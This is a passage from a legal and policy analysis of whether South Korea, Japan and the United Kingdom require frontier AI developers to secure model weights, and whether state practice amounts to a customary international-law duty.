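
Two other government plans might affect the developer later. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Liability would give developers a financial reason to improve their security if it extended to people harmed with a stolen model. But the consultation is about insecure products, and someone attacked with a stolen model may never have bought anything from the developer.

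#### British export control

British export control has the same limits as Japan's. Companies need a licence to transfer listed technology abroad, including electronically, and they may need one for unlisted technology that could help a weapons programme. Frontier weights do not appear to be on the British list, and a developer whose weights are stolen has not transferred them, so it needed no licence. These rules also do not require it to report the theft.

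### The three outcomes

| | Seoul | Tokyo | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have to protect the weights? | Arguably, in general terms, where they were on the network that runs its service | No | Only if it counts as a cloud provider |
| Must it report the theft? | Yes, within 24 hours | No | Probably not, because the service kept running |
| What sanction could it face? | A fine of up to 30 million won for not reporting, under the rules before the 2026 reforms | None | None, unless it is a cloud provider with poor security (up to £17 million) |
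| Which laws punish the thief? | Network Act | Unauthorised access law | Computer Misuse Act; National Security Act if the thief works for a foreign state |
| What small change would create a protection duty? | Designating frontier weights as a national core technology | A clause on weight security in the planned AI bill | Adding frontier developers to the NIS rules once the cyber bill is law |

South Korea could designate model weights as a protected technology without a new statute, because the industry minister can designate technologies after an expert committee reviews them. The developer would then have to protect the weights and report any theft, including one by an insider. But designation also brings controls on exports and foreign takeovers, and publishing weights online would presumably count as an export. Since the government favours open release, it would have to limit the designation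 to models that developers keep private, or exempt planned releases.

Existing laws would be harder to use in Japan. The Economic Security Promotion Act lists the infrastructure sectors, so the Diet would have to amend it to add AI development, as it did to add ports. The developer would then have to report intrusions into its important computers, but might not have to keep the weights secure. A simpler option would be a sentence in the planned AI bill requiring developers of highly capable models to take reasonable measures against theft, from the end of training onwards, and to report any theft they discover.

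Once the cyber bill becomes law, British ministers could extend it to the development of frontier models without another act. DLA Piper notes that the bill lets them bring more services into scope through secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines much less closely than a bill. The existing duty to take appropriate and proportionate measures would then apply to the systems that hold the weights, and the wider reporting test would cover a theft that had harmed nobody. Ministers would need to regulate developing a model and not only offering one to customers. Otherwise a developer could still have an unreleased model's weights stolen without having broken any rule.

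## What the gaps mean for claims of converging state practice

Governments increasingly agree that developers should protect frontier weights, but they do not agree that the law should require it. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have all recommended such protection without clearly requiring it of frontier developers. This is strong evidence against the claim that customary international law already obliges states to make developers secure their weights. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that companies and a few jurisdictions are moving towards similar rules.

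### The case for convergence

The most detailed case for convergence is *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. They compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found four recurring measures, which they call an "emerging global baseline": developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

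CSIS lists weight security separately from the four, within a group of security measures that it found in eight of the nine frameworks, the exception being a proposal by Anthropic. But those eight differ greatly in legal status.

| Framework | Legal status | Security measures? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Yes |
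| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, takes effect in stages from January 2027 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Optional way to comply with a binding law | Yes |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bills that had not passed when CSIS wrote | Yes |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposed transparency framework | Proposal | No |

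The nine that CSIS counted include no South Korean, Japanese or British law. South Korea and the UK are represented only by the Seoul commitments, which companies made at a summit the two governments hosted. CSIS did not count Article 32, although it had been in force for five months when the analysis ended in June 2026.

This selection suits the report's purpose of showing what a US federal law could borrow from the states and from abroad, but it cannot show what governments around the world have in common. METR's July 2026 summary of the laws that govern frontier developers covers only four, from the EU, California, New York and Illinois.

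CSIS's category of "security measures" also combines different duties. The EU requires protection, while the three American statutes require a developer to publish a security plan and follow it. CSIS observes that the state bills have moved towards "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations". Part of the apparent agreement on security is therefore that companies should describe their security measures.

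A ZDNet Korea news report, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), makes a broader version of the claim. It describes legal duties for frontier developers as spreading from the EU and American states to Australia, which has announced plans for a law. It mentions Article 32 alongside these examples. But the duties it describes are mostly risk assessment and incident reporting, and it mentions a duty to protect models from cyberattacks only for the EU.

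The claim that state practice is converging is most persuasive when promises and official advice are counted alongside laws. Since 2023, the EU and three American states have passed laws that cover weights, many leading developers have promised to guard them, and the South Korean, Japanese and British governments have all backed advice that developers should. No government appears to argue that developers may leave frontier weights unprotected. Someone could conclude that the countries without a law are just slower to pass one, and that an international duty is forming.

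CSIS describes similar policies and recommends building on them. It does not argue that international law requires them, a claim that has to meet a different test.

### When practice becomes law

According to the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a claim that a customary rule exists needs separate evidence of state practice and of states' acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). National statutes can count as practice. The conclusions are non-binding guidance, and the UN General Assembly took note of them in its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2019).

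The practice must be:

- **widespread**, though the Commission sets no minimum number of states;
- **representative**, which means that it includes different regions and interests, and especially the states most involved in the activity;
- **consistent** enough to show a pattern, although a few exceptions do not matter.

The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases (Germany / Denmark; Germany / Netherlands)* (1969) shows how demanding this test can be. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, which draws the boundary equally far from each country's coast. Germany had not ratified the treaty containing this method, so its neighbours argued that equidistance had become customary law. The Court required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among states whose interests were specially affected. It found about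 fifteen examples of equidistance boundaries insufficient. Many of the states involved belonged to the treaty or soon joined it, so they were presumably applying it, and the Court saw no evidence that the others had felt legally bound to use the method.

Similar behaviour is therefore not enough to establish a rule of customary international law. A government may require weight security because it fears theft, wants to protect its industry or wants to follow a neighbour's example. Its law then adds to the practice, but it is not evidence that the government felt legally obliged to pass it.

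CSIS's explanation of the convergence suggests motives of this kind. It attributes the similarities to "coevolution", in which the same experts, companies and campaign groups helped draft several frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then led a working group on the EU code. After California passed SB 53, other state legislatures moved towards its wording. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent. None of this makes the laws less valuable, but it explains why they are similar without assuming that governments believed they had an international duty.

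Their newness is a smaller problem. The Commission rejects "instant custom" but requires no minimum period, so a rule could in principle emerge within a few years if enough states acted and gave legal reasons for doing so.

### How many states do the existing laws represent?

The EU's AI Act could count as the practice of up to 27 countries. The International Law Commission says an international organisation's practice can be treated as that of its members, most clearly where they have given it exclusive powers. The EU adopted the Act mainly under its internal market powers, which it shares with its members, so the Act does not automatically count as their practice. However, the members' governments approved it, and the Commission gives more weight to practice that many members endorse.

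Even on this generous count, the 27 states are only 14% of the UN's 193 members, and all are in one region. By comparison, about 40 governments have published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. In *National Position of the Republic of Korea*, a brief from the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, Shin (2025) notes that people may doubt whether even that many are enough to set international norms.

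The reason for the members' conduct also matters, because a French or Polish official who helps to enforce Article 55 is applying EU law. The International Law Commission does not treat compliance with a treaty or with domestic law as acceptance of a customary rule. The International Court of Justice was not persuaded by the equidistance boundaries for much the same reason.

#### Who speaks for the United States?

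The Commission attributes the conduct of territorial units such as California, New York and Illinois to the country as a whole, although they are not states in the international sense. It usually gives more weight to the central government, particularly the executive, which conducts foreign relations. If different parts of a country act inconsistently, its practice may count for less.

The federal government has not followed the three states. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House recommended a federal law that would override them. In June, it introduced a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models.

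The White House objects to the burden of state regulation rather than to weight security in particular. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for preventing malicious actors from stealing advanced American technology. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two Anthropic models, which shows it will use binding orders when it considers a model sensitive enough. But that order controlled who could use the models, and CSIS does not describe it as setting a standard for storing their weights.

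Congress could make the American position clearer. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would build federal rules around the same core measures as the state laws and override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it with a clause on weights, the United States would have national practice on the subject, but for now it is only its sponsors' proposal for discussion.

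#### The laws do not impose the same duty

Even if the three state laws represented the whole country, they would be evidence of a different duty from the EU's. The Commission cites the *Fisheries* case, in which some countries applied a ten-mile limit and others applied different limits. The International Court of Justice concluded that the ten-mile rule had not become general law. Similarly, the EU requires adequate protection for models it presumes risky above 10^25 FLOPs, while the three states require a published plan for models above 10^26 FLOPs.

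The difference in thresholds affects many models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOPs and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, the EU's presumption covers about eighteen models, about six times as many as the American threshold.

Each law expects the largest developers to have some security for their weights and to be able to explain it, and a defender of the convergence claim could point to this as a shared core. But a rule made only of this core would let the developer decide how much security to have, and there would still be no evidence that anyone regards it as an international obligation.

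### Do three missing countries make the practice unrepresentative?

The Commission considers it indispensable to look at "specially affected" states, meaning those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For example, it says that identifying a rule on foreign investment requires examining both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. By analogy, a rule on weight security would need support from the countries where developers keep their weights and from those where a thief could do harm, which include almost every country.

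Companies in South Korea, Japan and the UK build large models, and the three countries' hospitals, banks and power grids would be targets for anyone who stole a model with strong hacking abilities. A supposed general practice that omits China (whose laws CSIS also did not count), the American federal government and these three countries leaves out most of the countries that build advanced AI.

The best reply is that few frontier developers are based in the three countries. The Commission looks for states that have had an opportunity to apply the rule. The silence of a country with no coast and no ships is weak evidence about the law of navigation, and a country that has never had a frontier developer may likewise have had no reason to consider weight security.

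This reply is somewhat persuasive for Japan, but much less so for the United Kingdom and South Korea. Google DeepMind is based in London, where Parliament can regulate it. South Korea has already written safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and it could have included weight security among them but did not.

A country can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, even if it has no developers of its own. The EU and South Korea already do this, and Japan plans to.

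The reply that only countries with several frontier developers matter creates a further difficulty for the convergence claim. On that view, the practice of the United States and China matters most, and the United States has no national requirement that developers secure model weights. Excluding South Korea, Japan and the UK would therefore make this gap in American law more important.

### What the silence means

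The lack of a law is not enough to show state practice. The Commission counts inaction as practice only if it is deliberate, and warns that this cannot be assumed. The government must know it is holding back, as when it decides not to prosecute a foreign official.

Of the three countries, the UK comes closest to having deliberately decided against requiring developers to secure weights. Its government recommended protecting weights in 2023, promised a law on frontier developers in 2024, omitted it from its plans in 2026 and then publicly defended that choice. Ministers knowingly declined to pass a general AI law, but none of them appears to have considered and rejected a separate duty to secure weights.

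There is weaker evidence that South Korea's gap is deliberate. The Ministry of Science and ICT has written detailed rules on risk and incidents, but nothing in the drafts or the public debate suggests that it considered weight theft and decided to leave it out. Its grace period for fines is deliberate, but it concerns only the enforcement of existing duties. Japan's government is still revising its AI law, so the current gap is weak evidence of its final position.

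Silence is therefore weak evidence that the three governments reject a duty. According to the Commission, a state's failure to react to other states' practice can show that it accepts a duty, but only if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond and was in a situation that called for a response.

The EU's law could call for a response from the three governments, since it binds Korean, Japanese and British companies that sell their own frontier models in Europe. If none of the governments ever objects, that would suggest they accept the EU's right to set conditions for its own market, but not that they feel obliged to pass the same law at home. The EU also began enforcing its rules only in August 2026, so they have had little time to object.

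Governments' reasons for not legislating are more informative than the lack of legislation itself. When a state breaks a rule it accepts, it usually denies the breach or claims an exception. The International Court of Justice held in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) that such a defence tends to confirm the rule. British ministers instead argue that a law could cut off the country's access to American models, and Japanese officials have argued that detailed rules could hold back innovation. These policy arguments suggest that neither government believes international law has settled the question. This inference is limited because apparently nobody has publicly asked either government whether it has an international duty to protect weights.

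Britain has not exempted itself from a future rule of international law either. A country can do so as a "persistent objector" if it clearly objects while the rule is forming, tells other states and keeps objecting. Jonathan Reynolds's remarks to the BBC against legislating alone were about British policy, and a court would be unlikely to treat them as an objection to such a rule.

### Agreement on content, but not on obligation

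The voluntary texts are better evidence of what the three governments think. Japan and the UK agreed the Hiroshima code, and agencies from all three countries endorsed the secure development guidelines. The Commission includes "administrative guidance to the private sector" in state practice, so it would be wrong to ignore these documents merely because they are advisory.

Government guidelines on securing model weights are evidence of a practice of giving advice. A government that advises developers to secure their weights but leaves the decision to them is acting as it would if it had no duty to compel them. More governments publishing the same advice would not change this.

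The governments' choice of a non-binding form is also evidence about *opinio juris*. Under the Commission's conclusions, a text that states adopt at an international conference cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it can show what they believe the law to be. The Commission also concluded that a practice does not reflect custom if states consider themselves legally free to disregard it. The G7 called the Hiroshima code "voluntary guidance" and addressed it to organisations developing AI, but did not declare that states must regulate those organisations.

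The UK has reasoned similarly about cyber operations. UN experts had agreed a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. In its 2021 paper on international law in cyberspace, the British government argued that states' description of this norm as non-binding indicated that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule. It could make the same argument about the Hiroshima code.

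A serious counterargument draws on the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the International Court of Justice accepted that a series of non-binding resolutions can show a legal conviction gradually developing. The Hiroshima code could be an early step in such a series, since the G7 expected governments to develop more lasting rules while companies followed it.

The later texts are no stronger. Only companies made the Seoul commitments, and the New Delhi texts omitted model weights. Any text from Britain's 2027 G20 presidency would be better evidence of an emerging rule if it named weight security and described it as a legal obligation.

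Company promises cannot fill this gap because they are not state practice, though they may matter indirectly when governments endorse or respond to them. Even if every frontier developer reached RAND's highest security level, that would provide no new evidence that states consider themselves bound.

### Due diligence and the choice of means

If due diligence requires states to take reasonable steps against harm but lets them choose which ones, a government might meet its duty by testing models, advising developers or sharing intelligence about thieves. On this argument, the three countries may have the relevant practice even without the missing statutes.

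#### What the three governments have said

The argument depends on a duty that binds states, and governments disagree about whether such a duty exists in cyberspace. They usually start from the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. *Due diligence*, a page in the online legal reference Cyber Law Toolkit, collects governments' official positions on how this rule applies to cyber operations.

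| Government | Position on due diligence in cyberspace |
|---|---|
| Japan | A binding obligation |
| South Korea | The principle applies, and states need to take care that activities in their jurisdiction do not harm other states |
| United Kingdom | A voluntary norm of responsible behaviour |

South Korea announced its position at a UN meeting in New York on 7 July 2025. In *Government of Republic of Korea Announces its Position* (2025), the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that papers of this kind help build the state practice from which international norms form. According to the longer Korean version of Shin's brief, the government thinks a country should count as knowing about malicious activity once the victim state has formally notified it, and that it then needs to cooperate without delay and stop the activity.

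The phrase "need to" is weaker than "must", so the Korean paper leaves some doubt about how far the government considers itself bound. Shin treats due diligence as a legal obligation and warns that it could place a heavy burden on South Korea. Attackers often route operations through the country's fast networks, and a state with greater technical ability has to do more.

Accounts of the British position also conflict. The Cyber Law Toolkit lists the UK among the states that regard due diligence as non-binding, but a comparative table in Shin's Korean text describes a British duty to take reasonable measures. The UK itself argued in 2021 against a specific customary rule, which supports the Toolkit's reading.

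South Korea and Japan have both been wary of new treaties on cyberspace. EU Cyber Direct, a project on cyber diplomacy, reports that South Korea preferred a "soft law" approach and saw no immediate need for a binding agreement. The project also reports that Japan called talks on such an agreement "premature". Japan was concerned that a new treaty might undo earlier agreement that existing international law applies online. Its caution is therefore compatible with its view that due diligence already binds states.

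The law on due diligence may become clearer. The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In a first report in April 2026, the Commission's special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence remains unclear.

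#### Would the duty cover stolen weights?

Even a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace would fit the theft of weights poorly. According to UNIDIR, the *Corfu Channel* judgment suggests that the duty applies only when a state knows of a potential harm coming from its territory and has a real possibility of preventing or reducing it by reasonable action.

Suppose a thief copies weights from a server in London, takes them to another country and uses them to attack a hospital in Brazil. The attack need not pass through British networks. The theft took place on British territory, and its immediate victim is a company in Britain. Unless the British government knew that the thief was at work, it would be hard to argue that Britain had knowingly allowed anyone to use its territory against Brazil.

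General awareness that thieves want model weights would probably not be enough to oblige a state to act. In a 2021 report, UN experts expect a state to act when it is aware of a wrongful operation or has been notified of one in good faith, but they do not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. The Cyber Law Toolkit concludes that due diligence of this kind "does not entail a duty of prevention". A rule requiring companies to secure their weights before an attack is mainly preventive.

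The law on cross-border harm is more promising. In 2001, the International Law Commission drafted articles under which states should take all appropriate measures to prevent hazardous activities from causing significant harm to other countries, or at least to reduce the risk. A lawyer could argue that storing a highly dangerous model is such an activity. The articles are limited to physical consequences, but Costa Rica argues that the underlying duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm through computer systems. Austria considers due diligence a standard that can change with new technology and assessments of risk.

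If many governments adopted these views, a state might one day have to prevent the careless storage of dangerous models, even if few countries had a statute on the subject. That would extend a general duty to a new danger. The Commission permits some deduction from general rules, but it wants lawyers to use such deduction cautiously and as an aid to examining what states do and believe. Costa Rica's examples of diligent behaviour are cybercrime laws, warnings to victim states and national incident response teams. It does not mention rules on how companies protect their own technology.

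#### Do testing institutes count as practice?

Britain's AISI and the security agencies of all three countries are government bodies, so their actions can count as state practice. If due diligence requires "reasonable steps", those steps could include testing and advice. That phrase is from Coco and de Souza Dias, two legal scholars whose research the Japanese government funded.

The Commission counts only practice that other states know about, so secret warnings to developers and confidential advice on their defences do not count until someone reveals them. This matters for weight security because the most useful help from an intelligence agency is likely to be secret. The institutes' published tests are also limited as evidence, because they mostly concern what models can do. Published guidance on protecting weights is more relevant, but it is voluntary.

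The argument's main weakness is that letting states choose how to meet a duty of due diligence undermines the claim that their practice is converging. If each state may choose its own means, the EU acts lawfully by requiring developers to protect model weights, and the UK acts lawfully by recommending that they do. Neither choice then shows that states must do what the EU does. Due diligence could therefore help defend a country against a charge of breaking international law, but that country's voluntary guidance still does not support a compulsory rule.

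If international law did require states to prevent this harm, a government whose only defence was that it had issued advice might still be in breach, since Voigt's account of the 2025 climate opinion suggests that such a duty calls for laws and enforcement. Britain has specialists but no power over developers, so it would find it harder than the EU to show that it had complied.

### Which claims survive

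"Convergence" covers several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Does it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers make similar promises about weights | Yes | Many signed the Seoul commitments, though some disclose little about their security |
| The three governments agree that weights need protection | Yes | All three have backed advice that says so |
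| A few jurisdictions regulate the security of weights | Yes | The EU, California, New York and Illinois have laws |
| Those jurisdictions impose the same duty | No | The EU requires protection, and the three states require disclosure |
| States generally require developers to secure frontier weights | No | Most of the leading AI countries have no clear duty |
| Customary law obliges states to impose such a requirement | No | The practice is narrow, and there is little sign of *opinio juris* |
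| A wider duty to prevent harm could come to cover weights | Uncertain | States disagree about due diligence, and the Commission is still studying it |

The claim about what states generally require would be the easiest to revive. South Korea, Japan and Britain could each add a duty to secure model weights through rules they are already drafting or revising. The practice would then include two Asian countries and Britain, which is outside the EU and home to Google DeepMind. A US federal law would strengthen the claim further.

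More statutes would not be enough to support the claim of a customary rule. The Commission treats legislation as mostly the result of political choices, and finds it valuable as evidence of *opinio juris* particularly when a government specifies that customary law requires the legislation. A minister could say this when introducing a bill, or a foreign ministry could say it in a position paper like South Korea's. A treaty would be more direct because it would bind its parties without proof of a customary rule.
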